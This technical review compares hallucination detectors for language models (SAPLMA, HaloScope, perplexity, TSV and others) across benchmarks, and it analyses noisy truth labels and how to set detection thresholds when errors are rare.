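The benchmark has 17 datasets. Eight test question answering, and the others cover tasks such as summarising, mathematics, writing code and calling software tools. Four models responded to all 17, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses by the procedure described in the first section. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same share of untruthful responses in each part.

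The next table gives the average AUROC over the eight question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Use of true labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | training | 81.03% | 76.04% | 80.88% | 73.98% |
| MIND | training | 77.52% | 78.40% | 75.40% | 78.31% |
| Perplexity | none | 75.99% | 71.24% | 66.64% | 67.20% |
| HaloScope | choice of settings | 60.57% | 60.89% | 59.23% | 56.64% |
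| CCS | direction of the score | 55.51% | 53.82% | 58.24% | 61.70% |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the model found its own answer:

exp( −(1/T)·Σ log p_t )

Here p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t, and T is the number of tokens. Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 50%, and 1.11 if every token has a probability of 90%. Calculating it needs no pool, embeddings or training, yet it beat HaloScope by 7 to 15 points on all four models. On the two Qwen models, asking the model to mark its own answer as correct or incorrect did better still, with AUROCs of 76.85% and 73.91%.

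SAPLMA's lead over HaloScope, between 15 and 22 points, is too large to be due to chance. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the 95% interval for SAPLMA's AUROC was 81% to 84%, while HaloScope's AUROC was 56%. On the much smaller TruthfulQA test set, SAPLMA's interval was 68% to 82%, and HaloScope's AUROC was 60%.

Li and colleagues trained MIND's classifier on the benchmark's true labels, because MIND's own method of automatically labelling Wikipedia continuations doesn't suit tasks such as writing code. MIND is therefore a second supervised probe in this comparison, although their overview of the methods lists it as unsupervised, and its results are not evidence that the automatic labelling works.

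Results on the other tasks vary more. These are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Multilingual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 77.98% | 66.60% | 83.32% | 71.24% | 93.15% | 68.22% |
| MIND | 65.23% | 61.79% | 84.08% | 63.95% | 92.18% | 72.68% |
| Perplexity | 70.76% | 64.35% | 78.34% | 63.78% | 83.24% | 69.21% |
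| HaloScope | 61.28% | 51.67% | 63.95% | 65.03% | 62.05% | 67.17% |
| CCS | 54.43% | 54.08% | 68.97% | 53.58% | 52.63% | 50.78% |

No detector did well on summaries, where the best of the 16 reached 67.65%. HaloScope came close to SAPLMA only on multilingual reading, and it slightly beat perplexity on code. The code results are less reliable than the others because GPT-4o-mini also judged the programs, even though both code datasets come with tests. A larger model did not help HaloScope. On the seven datasets that Li and colleagues tried with Llama-3.3-70B, HaloScope averaged 60.7%, compared with 71.8% for perplexity and 75.7% for SAPLMA.

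### How the benchmark's HaloScope differs from the original

Two of HaloScope's three authors, Du and Sharon Li, are also among the benchmark's authors, so the low scores are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the method. But the benchmark uses a simplified version:

| | Original | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | last token | average over the answer's tokens |
| Layer | chosen on validation questions | last available layer by default |
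| Score | squared positions, weighted by singular values | distance from the average along the leading directions, unweighted |
| Classifier | network with 1,024 hidden units | logistic regression |
| Data for choosing settings | 100 validation questions | labelled training set |

The choice of layer could matter most, because Du and colleagues got their best results with HaloScope from layers in the first half of the model. SAPLMA also uses the last layer by default, so that layer does contain information about truth. But HaloScope uses only the directions along which the answers vary most, and in the last layer these may mostly reflect which token comes next. A supervised probe can find a direction related to truth even if the answers vary little along it.

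On TriviaQA, the benchmark's version had nearly 6,000 labelled answers for choosing settings, about 60 times as many as the original's validation set, so a shortage of these labels can't explain the result.

Some of the HaloScope figures must also be wrong. On nine of the 17 datasets, including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and CoQA, its AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B are identical to two decimal places. The two models generate different answers and have embeddings of different sizes, so this can't be a coincidence. Perhaps one model's results ended up in both columns. The Qwen figures have no such duplicates and are just as low.

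Li and colleagues also reverse a detector's scores when this raises its AUROC on the test set, so no reported AUROC can fall below 50%. This helps weak detectors most, especially on small test sets. HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, has only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and the reported AUROCs imply that 23 are in one class and 10 in the other. With the reversal, random scores would average an AUROC of about 59% on those answers. On TriviaQA, which has nearly 2,000 test answers, the effect is negligible.

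HaloScope outperformed SAPLMA in one small experiment. To measure running time, Li and colleagues ran the detectors on at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which leaves about 60 per dataset for training. HaloScope averaged 68.5% and SAPLMA 58.3%, although SAPLMA is about 11 points ahead on the full datasets. HaloScope may well need fewer labels because it uses them only to choose a few settings, while SAPLMA trains a network on them directly. But with about 20 test answers per dataset, each average has a standard error of roughly 7 points. Perplexity scored 77.3% in the same experiment. Perplexity and HaloScope each took about 5 seconds per 100 examples, while most methods that sample five extra answers took more than 400 seconds.

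### Re-runs on newer models

Ye and colleagues reran HaloScope and TSV as baselines for FLaG, using the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used released code for HaloScope and labelled the answers with Qwen3-235B as the judge. The next table compares four tests of HaloScope on similar Llama models.

| Test | Model | Labels | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
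| Du and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | BLEURT | 78.6% | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | BLEURT | 70.6% | 76.2% | – |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-235B | 66.8% | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 59.5% | 56.3% | 60.3% |

In tests by Ye and colleagues, HaloScope beat perplexity by an average of 5 points with Llama and 11 with Qwen, but it did not beat perplexity on average in OpenHalDet. In both comparisons, perplexity was clearly better on TriviaQA with Llama.

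TSV's scores fell further. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 63.94% with Llama and 57.96% with Qwen, compared with 84.2% and 87.3% in its original tests, even though Ye and colleagues gave it labels for the whole training set, far more than the original 32. An ordinary linear probe reached 70.73% and 68.01% on the same answers. These results raise doubts about TSV's original advantage but don't refute it, because Ye and colleagues don't describe their settings for TSV, including the layer at which they added the vector. Two of the researchers who developed TSV also worked on FLaG, and one of those two worked on HaloScope.

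*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher AUROC for "HaloScope", 83.4% with Qwen3-14B, but uses the name for a different method. Its version compresses the averaged last-layer embeddings and trains a logistic regression on about 17,000 labelled responses, so it is a supervised probe. The labels record how often other sampled answers contradict a claim in the response, counting only those of the 20 samples that address the claim, so they don't measure whether the claim is true. The result therefore doesn't show how well HaloScope sorts an unlabelled pool.

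### Faulty truth labels

BLEURT agreed with a person on only 65 of the 100 answers that Ye and colleagues audited. The 95% interval is about 55% to 74%, so even at the upper end, at least a quarter of its labels were wrong. The audit did not cover OpenHalDet's judge, GPT-4o-mini, which may be less accurate than Qwen3-235B.

The relation for two mixed pools shows how much such errors could matter. Suppose half of the answers are true and BLEURT mislabels a random 35% of each class. Of the answers it labels truthful, 65% are true, and of those it labels untruthful, 35% are. Measured against these labels, a perfect truth detector would have an AUROC of only

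½ + (0.65 − 0.35) × ½ = 65%

The ceiling is higher if most of the mistakes fall in one class, but it can't exceed 82.5% when 35% of all labels are wrong and the mistakes are random within each class.

TSV reached 84.2% against BLEURT's labels on TruthfulQA, so either BLEURT was more accurate on those answers than in the audit, or its mistakes followed a pattern detectable in the embeddings. In the second case, TSV may have learned to predict BLEURT's mistakes along with the truth, and its score would be lower under more accurate labels.

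Park and colleagues' own check supports this explanation. When GPT-4o replaced BLEURT as the source of labels, with the model and questions unchanged, TSV lost 9 points on TruthfulQA and SAPLMA lost 7.5. This is the clearest evidence for the effect of any single cause, but it does not fully explain TSV's later result. Ye and colleagues found 63.9% for TSV, about 11 points below the 75.1% it reached with GPT-4o's labels in the earlier check.

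Answer length is one likely source of patterned mistakes. ROUGE-L, the measure of shared wording, is usually calculated as

2 × (words shared in the same order) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.29. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.3, so the longer answer would count as a hallucination. If the reference is "New York", the answer "New Jersey" would pass with a score of 0.5. A detector that only recognises short answers could therefore appear to detect truth when tested against such labels.

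Length can also affect the detector's score. OpenHalDet includes a measure called length-normalised entropy, but Li and colleagues' formula for it averages the log-probabilities of whole sampled answers without dividing by their length. With this formula, an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, would look less certain than an answer of two tokens, each with a probability of 50%.

Neither OpenHalDet nor FLaG's comparison reports how well length alone predicts the labels, though this would be easy to test. Removing length and the six measures of token confidence from FLaG's inputs lowered its AUROC by 2.7 to 5.4 points on the four datasets, but this does not separate the effects of length and confidence. On TruthfulQA, Ye and colleagues found that FLaG did as well or better on longer answers.

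Labels based on consistency have a different fault, since they miss errors that a model repeats every time. Zhang and colleagues had five annotators check 2,000 claims against outside sources. The consistency labels agreed with the annotators on 89.4% of the claims. But of the about 373 claims that the annotators found false, roughly 147 (39%) were labelled reliable.

### Separating the causes

Changing the model seems to account for part of HaloScope's decline. Park and colleagues kept the original design and BLEURT's labels but used a newer Llama model, and the AUROC fell by 8 points on TruthfulQA and 1 on TriviaQA. With about 200 test answers, the standard error of the TruthfulQA difference is around 4 points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

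OpenHalDet's simplified version of HaloScope probably accounts for a larger part of the difference. Within each comparison, SAPLMA and HaloScope are tested on the same answers and labels, so the gap between them depends less on the labels and the model than either score does. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and CoQA together, this gap was 24 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 23 for Qwen3-8B in OpenHalDet, but only 9 for Llama-3-8B and 5 for Qwen-2.5-7B in the test with HaloScope's released code. Some of the difference between these gaps may come from SAPLMA, which also scored higher in OpenHalDet.

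Nobody has changed the layer, the averaging and the score one at a time on these answers, so it is unclear which of the simplifications is responsible. The type of classifier probably matters little, because a linear probe came within about 2 points of SAPLMA in tests by Ye and colleagues. The effect of token choice is harder to assess, because FLaG's AUROC fell to between 54% and 57% when Ye and colleagues replaced its usual inputs with the last token's embedding alone, but other detectors have done well with that embedding.

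The share of untruthful answers could also contribute to the decline, because HaloScope's score can rank answers in the wrong order when most are untruthful and can fail to find the relevant direction when few are. Neither comparison reports this share for its datasets. Varying the share while keeping the model and method fixed would show how much it contributes.

### Questions that differ from the pool

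OpenHalDet trains and tests each detector on the same dataset, so its results don't show how well detectors work when users ask about new topics. Ye and colleagues trained FLaG on one dataset and tested it on another, and its AUROC usually stayed close to that of a detector trained on the second dataset. FLaG transferred best between similar datasets, such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. TSV's vector, by contrast, lost 8 points when it moved from TruthfulQA to NQ Open. All of these datasets consist of short questions with reference answers, so performance could drop more in a move from trivia to legal or medical advice.

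A company may also replace the model. Ye and colleagues report AUROCs above 72% whenever they trained FLaG on one model and tested it on another. However, they don't explain how a detector built for Llama's 4,096-entry embeddings can process Qwen's 3,584-entry ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate detector for every model because models differ in embedding size and in which layers are most informative. It is safer to assume that a new model requires a new detector and new labels to test that detector.

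### Choosing a threshold when errors are rare

A change in the share of untruthful answers does not affect the AUROC, but it can make a detector useless in practice. Suppose the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves with the same spread, and the company sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 10% of true answers. A detector with an AUROC of 80% then catches 46% of the false answers, and one with an AUROC of 60%, about what HaloScope reached in OpenHalDet, catches 18%. The next table gives the percentage of flagged answers that are false.

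| Untruthful answers in the pool | AUROC of 80% | AUROC of 60% | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 43% | 30% |
| 10% | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

If 1% of 10,000 answers are untruthful, the better detector flags about 1,036 answers, of which 46 are untruthful. Reviewers would have to check more than 20 flagged answers to find each untruthful one, and would still miss 54 of the 100.

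Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off for their own detector, using the annotators' judgements as the truth. Of all the claims, 18.6% were false. Rejecting the 20% that the detector rated least certain lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. For every 1,000 claims, this removes 102 false claims and 98 true ones, and leaves 84 false claims among the 800 accepted. Rejecting 60% of the claims lowered the error rate only to 6.3%.

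A company with verified true answers can set a threshold without knowing how many errors the pool contains. For a new answer, it counts how many verified answers look at least as suspicious and calculates

q = (1 + that number) / (1 + number of verified answers)

If 39 of 999 verified answers have suspicion scores at least as high as the new answer's, q is 0.04. When the new answer is true and comes from the same distribution as the verified ones, the chance that q is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. Flagging every answer with a q of 0.05 or less therefore wrongly flags at most about 5% of true answers.

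Li, Magesh and Veeravalli extend this rule to several scores at once. They use it to predict which questions the model will tend to answer wrongly. With four scores, a target of 10% false alarms and a 10% safety margin, the method flags a question if the smallest of its four q values is at most 1.1%, the second smallest at most 2.2%, the third smallest at most 3.3% or the largest at most 4.4%. If the verified sample is large enough, the rate of false alarms stays below the target with high probability. The required sample size does not depend on the model or the dataset.

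This guarantee holds whether 30% or 1% of the answers are untruthful, but it does not cover how many errors the method will catch. It requires a representative sample of verified answers. Suppose the company's editors verified only answers to easy questions and set the threshold for 10% false alarms. If 40% of the true answers to hard questions exceed that threshold, and half of the true answers in the log are to hard questions, the false alarm rate across the log is 25%.
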